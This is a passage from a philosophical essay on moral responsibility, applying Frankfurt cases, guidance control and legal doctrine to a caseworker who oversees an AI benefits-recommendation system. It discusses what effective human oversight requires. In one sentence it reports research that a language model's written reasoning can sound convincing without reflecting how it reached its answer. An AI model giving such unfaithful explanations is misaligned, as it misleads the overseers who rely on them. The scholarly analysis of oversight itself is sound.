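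Fischer and Ravizza's "Sharks" case has the same structure. John sees a child drowning and decides not to swim out, unaware that sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. In a variant that Fischer discusses in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, there are no sharks, but the child drowns one second after John's decision, too soon for anyone to prevent it. Fischer thinks that John may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. John did not know of the obstacle and it did not affect his decision, just as Black's device did not affect Jones's. Yet the obstacle seems to excuse John's failure to save the child, while the device does not seem to excuse Jones's vote.

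In *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer concluded that someone can be responsible for an act he had no power to avoid, but is responsible for an omission only if he had the power to do what he omitted. Fischer explained this asymmetry by the kind of control that each allows. The learner driver controls the car by steering it, even though it was going to turn right anyway. Fischer and Ravizza later called this guidance control. Someone who does nothing has no act to guide, so the only control he can have is the power to act.

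A more recent defence, *Omissions, Moral Luck, and Minding the Epistemic Gap*, limits the asymmetry to direct responsibility, meaning responsibility that does not depend on an earlier choice. A lifeguard who cannot swim out because he got drunk on duty may therefore still be to blame.

Fischer and Ravizza eventually withdrew the simple asymmetry. One reason to doubt it is the case of Luke, an indifferent lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown. If Luke had considered a rescue, fear would have paralysed him. He does not know this, and the fear never arises because he is too lazy to think of helping. Luke could not have tried to help, but he seems responsible for not trying. His fear would have kept him from deciding to help, whereas the sharks would have stopped John only after he had decided, so Luke is more like Jones, and Bob is more like John. Fischer and Ravizza's later theory treats acts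 and omissions more alike, but Randolph Clarke objects in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* that it conflicts with quite clear judgements about particular cases.

*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (Swenson, 2016) uses omissions to argue against Frankfurt. If John is not responsible for failing to save the child, and there is no relevant difference between him and Jones, then Jones is not responsible for his vote either. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Cova, 2017) replies that there is a difference, because Jones's conduct explains his vote but John's does not explain why the child went unsaved. This reply is not entirely convincing, since John's indifference would be a natural part of any explanation of why no one swam out to the child.

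But their dispute is about Jones, and John's case is the one that matters for oversight, because a person overseeing an AI system usually errs by failing to stop a bad recommendation. Even if Frankfurt was right about acts, his cases give an organisation little reason to hold her responsible for failing to prevent a mistake she had no power to prevent. At most, it can blame her for not trying to stop it.

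### The caseworker and the hidden reversal

In version 4 of the disability case, the caseworker chooses "stop" for her own reasons, unaware that the system would have silently reversed any other choice. This resembles a Frankfurt case with software in Black's place. However, Black would have changed Jones's decision, while the system would have changed only the result of the caseworker's decision. She could have decided to continue the payment and clicked "continue", but the payment would still have stopped.

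Her position is closer to that of the man in John Locke's example. Somebody carries him, fast asleep, into a room and locks the door. He wakes to find someone he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. He could not have left the room, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. We can hold him responsible for deciding to stay without giving up the principle of alternative possibilities, because he could have decided otherwise.

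Both sides can therefore agree that the caseworker is responsible for her decision. Frankfurt's supporters can say that she acted for her own reasons, and defenders of the principle can say that she could have decided otherwise. Widerker's question about what she should have done is easy to answer. She should have chosen "continue". How much blame she deserves depends on how she reached her decision. If she ignored a doctor's letter in the file, she was careless. If she read a misleading file with proper care, her ignorance excuses her, just as it would have without the hidden reversal. She cannot clear herself in either case by pointing out that the payment would have stopped anyway, because that was not why she stopped it.

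It is less clear whether the caseworker is responsible for the claimant's loss. "Continue" passes the first three tests of an effective alternative but fails the fourth, because it would not have changed the outcome. *Reply to van Inwagen* discusses van Inwagen's view that a person is responsible for a fact only if she could once have prevented it. On that view, the caseworker is responsible for the fact that the payment stopped only if she once had some other way to prevent it.

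A case from William Rowe suggests the opposite. You throw a switch that sends a train onto another track, where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, someone else was ready to throw the switch if you did not. Rowe holds that you are responsible for the dog's death, although you could not have prevented it. The caseworker's click stopped the payment in much the same way.

Van Inwagen and Rowe may be judging slightly different things. The fact that the claimant's payment stopped would have been true whatever the caseworker did, but her click caused the particular stoppage that occurred. It seems reasonable to hold her responsible for stopping the payment, but not for the fact that the claimant ended up without it. The claimant can ask her why she stopped it and blame her if the answer is poor, but cannot complain that a better decision would have kept the payment going.

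The people who built the reversal are in Black's position. They made the loss unavoidable, but the reversal never operated, so it did not cause the loss. We can still blame them for being ready to overrule the caseworker and for hiding this from her. If they also built the part of the system that recommended "stop", and she relied on that recommendation, they may share responsibility for the loss itself.

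A system could prevent her from making a different decision as well as from changing the result. Suppose she would decide to continue the payment only if she opened the claimant's latest medical report, but the system would show her a convincing forgery if she tried. She does not bother to open it and chooses "stop". This is close to Pereboom's tax case, and she seems blameworthy even though she could not have reached the right decision. But she could have tried to open the report, and a defender of the principle can blame her for not trying. Most decisions at work involve some earlier step like this, so the two sides will often agree that a careless official is to blame and disagree only about what the official is to blame for.

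### Letting the recommendation pass

Now suppose that the recommendation takes effect automatically at five o'clock unless the caseworker intervenes. She suspects that it is wrong but cannot be bothered to check, so she lets it pass. As before, the system would have silently reversed any intervention.

She is now like Bob, whose telephone was dead. She is to blame for not checking the claim and for not trying to continue the payment. But she does not seem responsible for failing to keep the money coming, because she could not have done so. Rowe's case no longer helps to show that she is responsible for the loss, since she did nothing comparable to throwing the switch. *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* presents it as a general puzzle that people can seem responsible for the unavoidable results of their acts but not for those of similar omissions. It argues against the tempting explanation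 that acts cause their results in a way that omissions do not.

It would be odd if her responsibility depended on whether she clicked. An agency could replace the five o'clock deadline with a "confirm" button, but it is hard to believe that this alone would make her responsible for a loss she still could not prevent. Some conduct may also be both an act and an omission. By clicking "next case", for example, she both approves the recommendation and fails to override it. Cyr (2016) argues that when an omission is identical to an act, the asymmetry can lead to a contradiction, because to be responsible the person would both need and not need the power to do otherwise. One could reply that letting a recommendation pass is never the same as approving it. Clarke (2022), in *Responsibility for Acts and Omissions*, notes that not every omission is an act, but that leaves open whether this one is.

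It is safer to base blame on what she controlled in both versions: whether she checked the claim, what she decided and whether she tried to correct the mistake. She can be at fault in these ways whether or not the payment could have been saved.

Even the duty to try depends on what the caseworker believes. Storrs-Fox describes a poor runner who does not chase a thief because he is sure he could not catch her. He does not know that somebody has put a drug in his tea that makes him incredibly fast. He could have caught her, but he is plausibly not responsible for failing to, because he had good reason to think he could not. Similarly, a caseworker who has seen her earlier overrides disappear may reasonably think that another one would be pointless. She could still have this excuse after engineers had stopped the system from reversing her overrides, if nobody told her. It would not excuse her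 for failing to report the problem when she first noticed it.

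## Accounts that ground responsibility in something other than alternatives

If Jones is responsible for a vote he could not have avoided, something other than alternatives must make him responsible. Philosophers have proposed his attitude to his own motives, the way he reached his decision and the regard he showed for other people. T. M. Scanlon asked instead why people value having a choice. If one of these accounts is right, an official could be accountable for a decision even if her software left her no effective alternative.

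### Identifying with one's own will

Frankfurt gave his own answer in 1971, starting from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. On his view, a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her to act. He compared two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist his craving. The unwilling addict wants to stay clean, and when he gives in, he feels that a force other than himself has moved him. The willing addict likes his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will and is responsible for taking it, even though he would have taken it no matter which desire he wanted to act on.

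The comparison between the two addicts is also the best argument for Frankfurt's account. Neither has an alternative, so if the willing addict is more responsible, the difference must lie in their attitudes. The philosopher Greenspan says Frankfurt's theory of the will complements his attack on the principle of alternative possibilities, since Jones too acts for his own reasons.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire does not gain authority just by being about another desire. A person can feel alienated from her wish to be thin as easily as from her wish to eat. Frankfurt replied that someone can settle the matter by committing herself wholeheartedly to one desire, but other people might have shaped that commitment too. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes how this could happen on a film service, whose algorithm can become more accurate by predicting viewers'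 tastes better or by showing them the same kind of film until they come to like it. A caseworker who has followed a system's recommendations for years may likewise come to share its standards. She would then identify with her decisions even if she had never thought about those standards.

Frankfurt's account also fits poorly with weakness of will. An official who approves a recommendation without reading it because it is nearly five o'clock may dislike her laziness and wish it did not move her, but she is still to blame. Identification therefore seems more useful for explaining autonomy than for explaining blame.

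### Guidance control

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, published in full in 1998, a person has guidance control of an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is her own.

Responding to reasons involves both recognising them, which Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity, and acting on them, which they call reactivity. They require more receptivity than reactivity. The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to other people. Someone who thought that a £50 fine was a good reason not to park on the pavement, but that a £100 fine was not, would fail this test. For reactivity, it is enough that in some possible situation the same process would lead the person to act differently because there was good reason to.

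We use these possible situations only to describe the process, just as we can describe a thermometer by what it would read on a hotter day without being able to change the weather. The person does not need to be able to bring them about, so the account still does not require alternatives. To assess Jones, we consider his ordinary deliberation and ignore Black's idle device. If he had learned that the Republican was a crook, that deliberation might have led him to choose the Democrat. Jones therefore has guidance control despite the device.

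A decision-making process is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the method is random, so she has to accept that others will hold her to account for the result. An official who knowingly lets software decide for her is in a similar position, although she probably understands the software less well than she understands a coin.

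Fischer and Ravizza add that a person is responsible for the result of an action only if the result depends on what the person does, ignoring any backup that stayed idle. In version 4 of the disability case, the hidden reversal never operated, and without it a click on "continue" would have kept the money coming. On their theory, the caseworker can therefore be responsible for the claimant's loss even if she could not have prevented it.

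One attraction of the theory is that it doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. In *My Way Precis*, Fischer argues that our status as responsible agents should not depend on what theoretical physicists find. The theory also explains many ordinary excuses, since powerful drugs, brain damage and severe phobias can stop a person's decisions from responding to reasons.

However, weak reactivity may be too easy to achieve. Alfred Mele imagined an agoraphobic man who misses his daughter's wedding next door but would leave his house if it were on fire. He recognises the reasons for going to the wedding and would react to at least one reason to go out, so he seems to have guidance control. Yet few people would blame him for staying at home. Fischer could reply that a fire would set off a different process in him, but there is no agreed rule for deciding when two processes are the same.

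Another objection, closer to the problems of AI advice, is that a person can be good at recognising reasons in general and still have been unable to recognise the one that mattered. A conscientious caseworker would normally notice that a claimant had been in hospital. If the system left the hospital letter out of the file, her way of deciding was as good as ever, but she had no access to the reason for continuing the payment. An account based on guidance control can excuse her only if it adds a separate knowledge condition.

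Critics have also attacked the ownership condition, including two of the four Fischer says he was replying to in *Free Will Revolution Continued*. The condition seems to excuse anyone who has never seen himself as a fair target for blame. A skilled manipulator might also implant the belief that one is a fair target, along with everything else.

### Quality of will

In 1962, P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through emotions such as resentment and gratitude. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it much less. Strawson concluded that these emotions respond mainly to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. Excuses such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed" work by showing there was no ill will. We also suspend resentment towards people we can't treat as ordinary participants in a relationship,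 such as very young children.

Later philosophers, including David Shoemaker, developed this into theories of blame. The strongest argument for these theories is that they explain why having no alternative usually excuses people, even though alternatives aren't required for responsibility. "I had no choice" normally suggests that the person did not want to cause the harm. This doesn't hold for Jones, who would have voted the same way without the device. The same reasoning excuses the reluctant caseworker in version 1, but not the colleague who wanted to stop the payment anyway.

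Negligence is harder for Strawson's account to explain. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy may be very fond of the child, yet she still seems to be at fault. A defender of Strawson might reply that she would have remembered if she had cared enough, but people forget things that matter a great deal to them. This gap is serious because an official who misses an error in an AI recommendation will more often be tired or distracted than hostile.

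It is also hard to see a person's regard for others in a single click, because a careful official and an indifferent one leave the same log entry. To judge officials by their quality of will, an agency would need to ask what they considered and why they decided as they did.

### The value of choice

Scanlon argued that people have several reasons to want outcomes to depend on their own choices:

- Choosing often gets them something better. A diner who picks from the menu usually enjoys the meal more than one whose host ordered for him a week earlier.
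- A choice can express something about the person who makes it. A present means more when the giver picked it herself.
- Being allowed to choose can show that others regard someone as competent. An adult whose parents choose his career may find this humiliating, even if they choose well.

Scanlon used these reasons to explain when a person can fairly be left to bear a burden. In his main example, a city has to move some hazardous waste. Officials fence off the site and warn everyone to stay indoors. One resident hears the warning but goes to look out of curiosity, and the waste harms his lungs. Scanlon thinks the resident can fairly be left to bear this harm because the city put him in a good enough position to avoid it, not because he gave up his right to complain by choosing to go.

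Suppose another resident never hears the warning, although the officials did everything anyone could reasonably ask. She did not choose to run the risk, but on Scanlon's view she may have no more complaint against the city than the curious man has. Many people think his decision to go makes a difference, which is probably the main objection to the account.

Scanlon bases blame on a person's judgements and attitudes, and does not offer the value of choice as a theory of blame. The value of choice is better suited to penalties and working conditions. Suppose the agency in version 2 disciplines the caseworker for the lost payment. On Scanlon's approach, the agency has to show that it gave her good enough conditions for choosing well, not just that "continue" was available. A target that punishes overrides makes it hard to show that the conditions were good enough.

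The account also explains why options matter even if blame doesn't require them. A caseworker's knowledge of the claimant can improve the outcome only if her choice has some effect. In version 4 the agency seems to trust her, but the hidden reversal makes her choice useless to the claimant.

### From guidance control to meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Having a person involved is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little control over the operation.

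Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with how one person's mind works, but people also act through machines and organisations. In the disability case, the caseworker, the software and the agency's rules together form the process that stopped the payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Fischer and Ravizza's questions about an individual to this larger process, asking whether it responds to reasons and whether it belongs to someone.

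Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. They illustrate it with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The program classified new photographs well, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A benefits system could go wrong in the same way if it learned to recommend "stop" for people who returned their forms late, because many people who no longer qualified had done so. Its recommendations might be right most of the time, but they would not track whether people qualified.

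Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some threshold of reliability may be enough for tracking, so a single mistake does not prove that tracking has failed. They also allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers or lawmakers as well as the operator. A system that sometimes does not respond to its operator can therefore still be under meaningful human control. So can a system that people use for bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has control of it, and for that reason is clearly to blame.

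The tracing condition corresponds to ownership. We can trace the responsibility of van Inwagen's ambulance driver back to his decision to take the drug. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to groups of people. They require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

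The same person has to meet both parts of this condition. Suppose the developers of a benefits system know that it often misreads handwritten medical reports, but assume that caseworkers will catch the errors. The caseworkers know they are answerable for each decision but think the system is reliable. Neither group meets both parts, which creates a responsibility gap, meaning that a harm occurs for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend training. They also hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

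This theory has the advantage of not automatically assigning responsibility to whoever clicked last. In version 1, it directs attention to the person who disabled the options. Its weakness is that an agency could satisfy it without giving the caseworker any options, as long as the system tracked the right reasons and a manager understood the system. That may be enough to make somebody accountable, but the caseworker's review would still not be a safeguard.

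### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
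- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about a risk;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

On one account, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions might have all the power and knowledge he needs and use them to reject people of colour. He would be responsible for those rejections, but his oversight would be ineffective.

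Although Sterz and colleagues refer to guidance control, they define self-control as the ability to "decide for any path of action" in the situation. Frankfurt's Jones lacks that ability, because the device would prevent him from deciding for the Democrat. Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility is therefore closer to the principle of alternative possibilities than to Fischer and Ravizza's account. This is a sensible choice for oversight, whether or not blame requires alternatives, because an overseer's purpose is to prevent harm and she can't do that if nothing she does makes a difference.

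They warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where others ignore her actions by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. By this definition, "Continue" is a pseudo-option in version 4, but it is a real option in version 2 as long as supervisors do sign overrides. The idea of a pseudo-choice is broader because it also covers useful options that are too burdensome to take.

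The conditions can interfere with one another. Having to explain her decisions may make an overseer more attentive, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a bad recommendation stand because she fears her explanation won't be good enough. Boredom can also undermine self-control, for example when someone monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles and almost nothing happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but more satisfying work could make good ones more likely.

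Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because they hold that this varies with the setting. That is reasonable in a general theory, but an agency could then claim to meet the conditions while setting a very low standard for each.

### Whether a responsible person needs the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, base their argument on the knowledge condition for responsibility. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert uses a recommendation system to choose between job applicants. The system recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, recounts that Herbert has good grounds to think the system is fair, since it is accredited, and cannot see the reasons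 for its recommendation. Herbert knowingly rejects April's application but does not know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination.

They want to close this gap because people who can fairly be blamed for a decision have more reason to take care over it. They are less optimistic than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about keeping people responsible for fully autonomous systems. They propose leaving many decisions to a person and having the system explain its recommendations as a human expert would, by giving reasons. According to Kozlovski, they want the explanation to be brief and to state which facts counted for and against the recommendation, and how strongly.

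The argument is most persuasive when the person and the system each have part of the relevant information. Suppose the system recommends "stop" because it has found earnings under the claimant's name, and the caseworker knows that the claimant has a cousin with the same name. If she can see the reason, she will suspect a mistake. If she sees only the word "stop", she may assume that the system has found something important, and it would be harsh to blame her for failing to connect two facts when she had only one.

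But a person does not always need the system's reasons. If the caseworker studies the whole file and decides for herself that the claimant no longer qualifies, she can explain and defend that decision whatever produced the recommendation. Santoni de Sio argues that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. An explanation can also be wrong. Kozlovski cites research showing that a language model's written reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A caseworker who trusts such an explanation may be worse off than one who knows she has none.

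It would also be strange if an organisation could protect its staff from blame by buying software that nobody understands. Herbert may lack direct responsibility for the discrimination, but whoever chose an opaque system for hiring may still have to justify that choice. Herbert may have to as well, if he had a say in it or ignored signs that something was wrong.

### Choices that reasons do not settle

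So far, the disability case has had a right answer, because the claimant qualified for the payment. Suppose instead that the caseworker has one place on a rehabilitation course and two suitable applicants. One would probably benefit more, and the other has waited much longer. The caseworker might know everything relevant about them and still be unable to say that either has the stronger claim.

Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the usual test, which is to improve one option slightly. If careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one should settle the matter, but for someone torn between them it usually wouldn't.

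Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that how the options compare never justifies settling a hard choice by tossing a coin. She thinks a person can commit herself to one option and so create a new reason for it, shaping who she is. Chang therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and ask for human input. Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating but thinks a coin is fine for minor ones, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. This seems right, though few people would want an official to toss a coin for the place on the course.

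Kozlovski uses choices of this kind to criticise both conditions of meaningful human control. Tracking requires a system to respond to the balance of relevant reasons, but sometimes that balance favours no option. One proposal for implementing tracking ranks reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour and gives it rules for choosing between them. Kozlovski replies that such a ranking could require a common measure that doesn't exist. He imagines an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer must weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could assign a number to each and calculate an answer, but there would be no good reason to think it was the best one.

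The difficulty for tracing is that a true explanation of a choice may not justify it. Kozlovski's example is a meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. When the user points out that the pear is sweet, the system replies that this is a good reason to choose the pear, but that it chose the banana because the banana is creamy. The problem becomes serious when a doctor has to explain why one patient received an organ and another did not. Kozlovski thinks that such an explanation may be enough for accountability, since it can at least show that the decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons. He doubts that it is enough for the doctor to be answerable, or for the decision to reflect her own values.

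A doctor who chose without software would also be unable to show that her patient had the stronger claim, but she could say what she had given priority to and stand by it. If she only confirms a recommendation, the designers may have set the priorities, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice to make. So Kozlovski's objection applies mainly to systems that present an open choice as a settled one. The obvious remedy is to tell the doctor that both options are reasonable and let her decide, but Kozlovski notes that a system that made no recommendation in such cases could become much less useful if they are common.

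Wang doubts that current AI agents could recognise these cases reliably. Many combine their aims into a single score, so one option always wins unless there is an exact tie. Others list every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. That list includes hard choices but also easy ones, such as a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither method picks out the cases in which a person should deliberate further. Wang also criticises Chang for not discussing particular technologies, and argues that asking a person is not enough in many settings.

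Villiger argues that some choices would remain open even if an AI had no biases and its user were rational. In easy choices, the AI can find information faster and make more accurate predictions. In hard choices, it can help a person as she commits herself to an option, for example through a conversation that prompts her to reflect. In transformative choices, where a person cannot know beforehand how much she would value the outcome, the AI cannot supply the missing knowledge. Villiger concludes that if the values of the options do not determine a rational choice, adding AI will not change that.

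In hard choices, people need alternatives for the decision to be their own, not to escape blame. If both applicants for the course have a good claim, the caseworker does no wrong by choosing either of them, but the decision is hers only if she has an alternative.

### The accounts applied to the caseworker

The table applies these accounts to the original disability case, in which the claimant does qualify. To make the verdicts comparable, it assumes that the caseworker in version 1 doubts the recommendation, has no way to keep the payment going and clicks "stop" only because nothing else works. In version 2 she also doubts the recommendation, but follows it to avoid missing her target, even though supervisors do sign overrides. In versions 3 and 4 she agrees with the recommendation after a careless look at the file.

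| Account | Version 1: only "stop" works | Version 2: overrides are costly | Version 3: options are open, with evidence | Version 4: hidden reversal | What a design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of alternative possibilities | Not to blame | Can be to blame, unless the cost was unbearable | Can be to blame | Can be to blame for her decision, but not for the fact that the money stopped | An option that she can take and that changes the outcome |
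| Identification | Not to blame, since she did not want to act this way | Depends on whether she endorses putting her target first | To blame if she endorses deciding this way | Same as version 3 | No hidden shaping of her motives |
| Guidance control | Not to blame, since her judgement did not guide the result | To blame, unless the pressure stopped her responding to reasons | To blame | To blame for the loss too, since the reversal stayed idle | A decision process that responds to reasons and is her own |
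| Quality of will | Not to blame, since she showed no disregard | Depends on how much she cared about the claimant's loss | To blame if her carelessness shows indifference | Same as version 3 | A way to see what she considered and why |
| Value of choice | A penalty would be unfair | A penalty is unfair if the agency could reasonably have given her better conditions | She has little complaint about a penalty | She can object to a penalty for the loss | Good enough conditions for choosing well |
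| Meaningful human control | Look to whoever disabled the options | The target may make the process respond to the wrong reasons | She can be the responsible person if she understands the system and her role | Look to the builders, since she misunderstands the system | Response to the relevant reasons, and a person who understands the system and their role |
| Effective oversight | Ineffective, since she has no causal power | She has causal power, but the target weakens her intentions | She has causal power, but does not use the evidence | Ineffective, since her other options are pseudo-options | Causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions |
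| Reason explanations | Reasons would not help, since she cannot act on them | She needs reasons to judge whether to override | She has the reasons and can answer for ignoring them | Depends on whether she could see the system's reasons | The main reasons for and against, with their strength |

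## How criminal and professional liability treat a person who had no real choice

Courts have to decide who is liable even though philosophers still disagree about Jones and Black. Judges often sound as if they accept the principle of alternative possibilities, but the rules they apply only partly fit it.

### Two rulings of 1952

In 1952 the German Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest court for criminal cases, explained that finding someone guilty means reproaching them for choosing to do wrong when they could have chosen to obey the law. Hörnle (2016), in *Guilt and Choice in Criminal Law Theory*, remarks that the court was brief about this, as if it were self-evident. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2009, basing the requirement of guilt on human dignity and on people's freedom to decide between right and wrong.

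The US Supreme Court decided *Morissette v. United States* in the same year as the German ruling. Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from government land in broad daylight, and he told investigators he thought nobody wanted them. Prosecutors charged him with knowingly stealing government property. The Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether he meant to steal. The Court wrote that the idea that a crime requires intention is as persistent in mature legal systems as belief in free will and in the "ability and duty of the normal individual to choose between good and evil".

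These rulings support the principle less than their wording suggests, because both courts were considering what a defendant knew or believed. Morissette could easily have left the casings where they were. The German case was about people who do not realise their conduct is illegal. Their mistake excuses them completely if they could not have avoided it, and may reduce their punishment if they could. That rule does depend on whether they had an alternative, but the relevant alternative is finding out what the law says.

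Hörnle thinks the German formula is false. In her example, a Mrs Miller stabs her husband. To convict her under the formula, a court must claim that she could have decided differently at that moment. Hörnle replies that Mrs Miller's decision depended on the state of her brain at the time, and that a random event in her brain would hardly make her more to blame. Hörnle would keep criminal punishment but have courts blame Mrs Miller only for violating her husband's rights.

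One answer is that the law never needed such a strong claim. *Free will beyond confusion* argues that German and American criminal law assume only that people are usually at least minimally rational. German law, for example, treats anyone over 14 as responsible unless something like a mental illness impairs their insight or self-control. Either way, Hörnle's objection hardly affects the caseworker in version 1 of the disability case, because Hörnle separates freedom in making up one's mind from freedom from outside pressure, and a disabled button is an outside obstacle.

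### Capacity and fair opportunity

H. L. A. Hart gave a more careful account of what the law requires, holding that people we punish should have had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them (quoted in Greenberg, *But What Does that Say About Me?*). By that test, the law should not punish the caseworker in version 1, who had no such opportunity. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, say that moral philosophers tend to focus on capacities and neglect a person's situation, which criminal lawyers take more seriously.

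In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart justified excuses in criminal law by comparing them with the rules on wills and contracts. A court can set aside a contract signed under threat because it does not represent the signer's real choice. Excuses similarly make criminal liability depend on a person's choices. Hart described the law as a "choosing system", in which people can know roughly what penalties their actions would carry and decide for themselves how to act. If accidents were no excuse, anyone who stumbled into a stranger could go to prison for it, and nobody could plan their life to avoid punishment.

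Hart preferred this to an explanation he found in Jeremy Bentham, who thought that punishing people who could not have obeyed was a waste, since the threat of punishment could not have influenced them. Hart objected that punishing such people might still deter others, including those who hope to get away with a false excuse. If we refuse to punish them anyway, we protect individuals even if that means preventing less crime. Nayfeld, in *Criminal Responsibility*, therefore finds that Hart's rule rests on liberty and justice, not on utility. Similarly, the benefits agency might make its caseworkers more careful by punishing every wrong decision, avoidable or not, but that would not make the punishments fair.

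### Acts, omissions and threats

Three doctrines apply the idea of a fair opportunity. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a crime must include a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts. But the caseworker in version 1 moved her own hand and knew what she was doing, so her click was voluntary even though no other button worked.

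The rule on omissions is closer to the principle of alternative possibilities. A person is liable for failing to act only if she had a duty to act, for instance because of her job or her relationship to the victim, and was able to act. A lifeguard with a broken leg does not commit a crime by failing to swim out, although she might by failing to shout for help. This agrees with Fischer's original view of omissions. The rule would also protect a caseworker who let a recommendation take effect because the system gave her no way to intervene.

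The third doctrine, duress, can excuse a person who broke the law because of a threat. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* explains that a potential victim has the right to self-defence against an attacker who is excused, but not if the attack is justified.

A person can plead duress even though she could have defied the threat and suffered the consequences. Under the Model Penal Code, the test is whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted. English law is stricter. It normally requires a threat of death or serious injury, and it does not allow the defence for murder. So the caseworker in version 2, who follows a bad recommendation because overrides count against her target, could not plead duress in England, even if she was likely to lose her job. Hart was more willing to treat economic pressure as an excuse. He discussed a man whom starvation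 "forces" to steal, and accepted that the law should perhaps excuse people in extreme need.

Hart also explained why judges are more willing to accept ignorance as an excuse than a loss of self-control. It is fairly easy to show that someone did not know a gun was loaded, but much harder to show that he could not resist an impulse, because the evidence comes largely from him. AI-informed decisions raise the same practical problem, since an agency's records may show which options the caseworker had on her screen but will not show how frightened she was of missing the target.

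### Liability when the person could not have done better

Other parts of the law are hard to reconcile with the principle, including negligence, which means harming someone by taking less care than the law requires. Greenberg's example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without finding out that her patient is allergic to it. She did not know about the allergy, but Hart would say that she could have thought to ask if her memory and judgement were normal. On his view, negligence is compatible with fair opportunity as long as courts consider what the particular person was capable of.

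Courts in negligence cases ask what a reasonable person would have done, so they often hold people liable for missing a standard they could not have met. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of an experienced one after she hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that she was not morally at fault but thought she should bear the risk because she was insured.

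Strict liability goes further, because a person can be liable despite taking every reasonable precaution. Hart mentions a ban on selling adulterated milk, which a shopkeeper can break without any way of knowing that the milk is adulterated. The shopkeeper arguably had an alternative, since nobody made him sell milk, but the defendant in *R v Larsonneur* (1933) had none, at least once she was in custody. Larsonneur, a Frenchwoman, had left Britain for Ireland when the British authorities ordered her to go. The Irish police deported her and handed her over to the British police, who charged her with being in the country without permission. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld her conviction, and lawyers have criticised the case ever since.

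Much of this evidence concerns who should pay, not who deserves blame, so it does little to show that the law rejects the principle of alternative possibilities. *From Neuroscience to Law* treats these as separate kinds of legal responsibility. The learner driver's case was only about compensation, but Larsonneur faced a criminal conviction, so her case is a real exception to the principle. Hart thought the law compromises between fairness and other values, and he noted that strict liability is mostly confined to petty offences and usually leads only to a fine.

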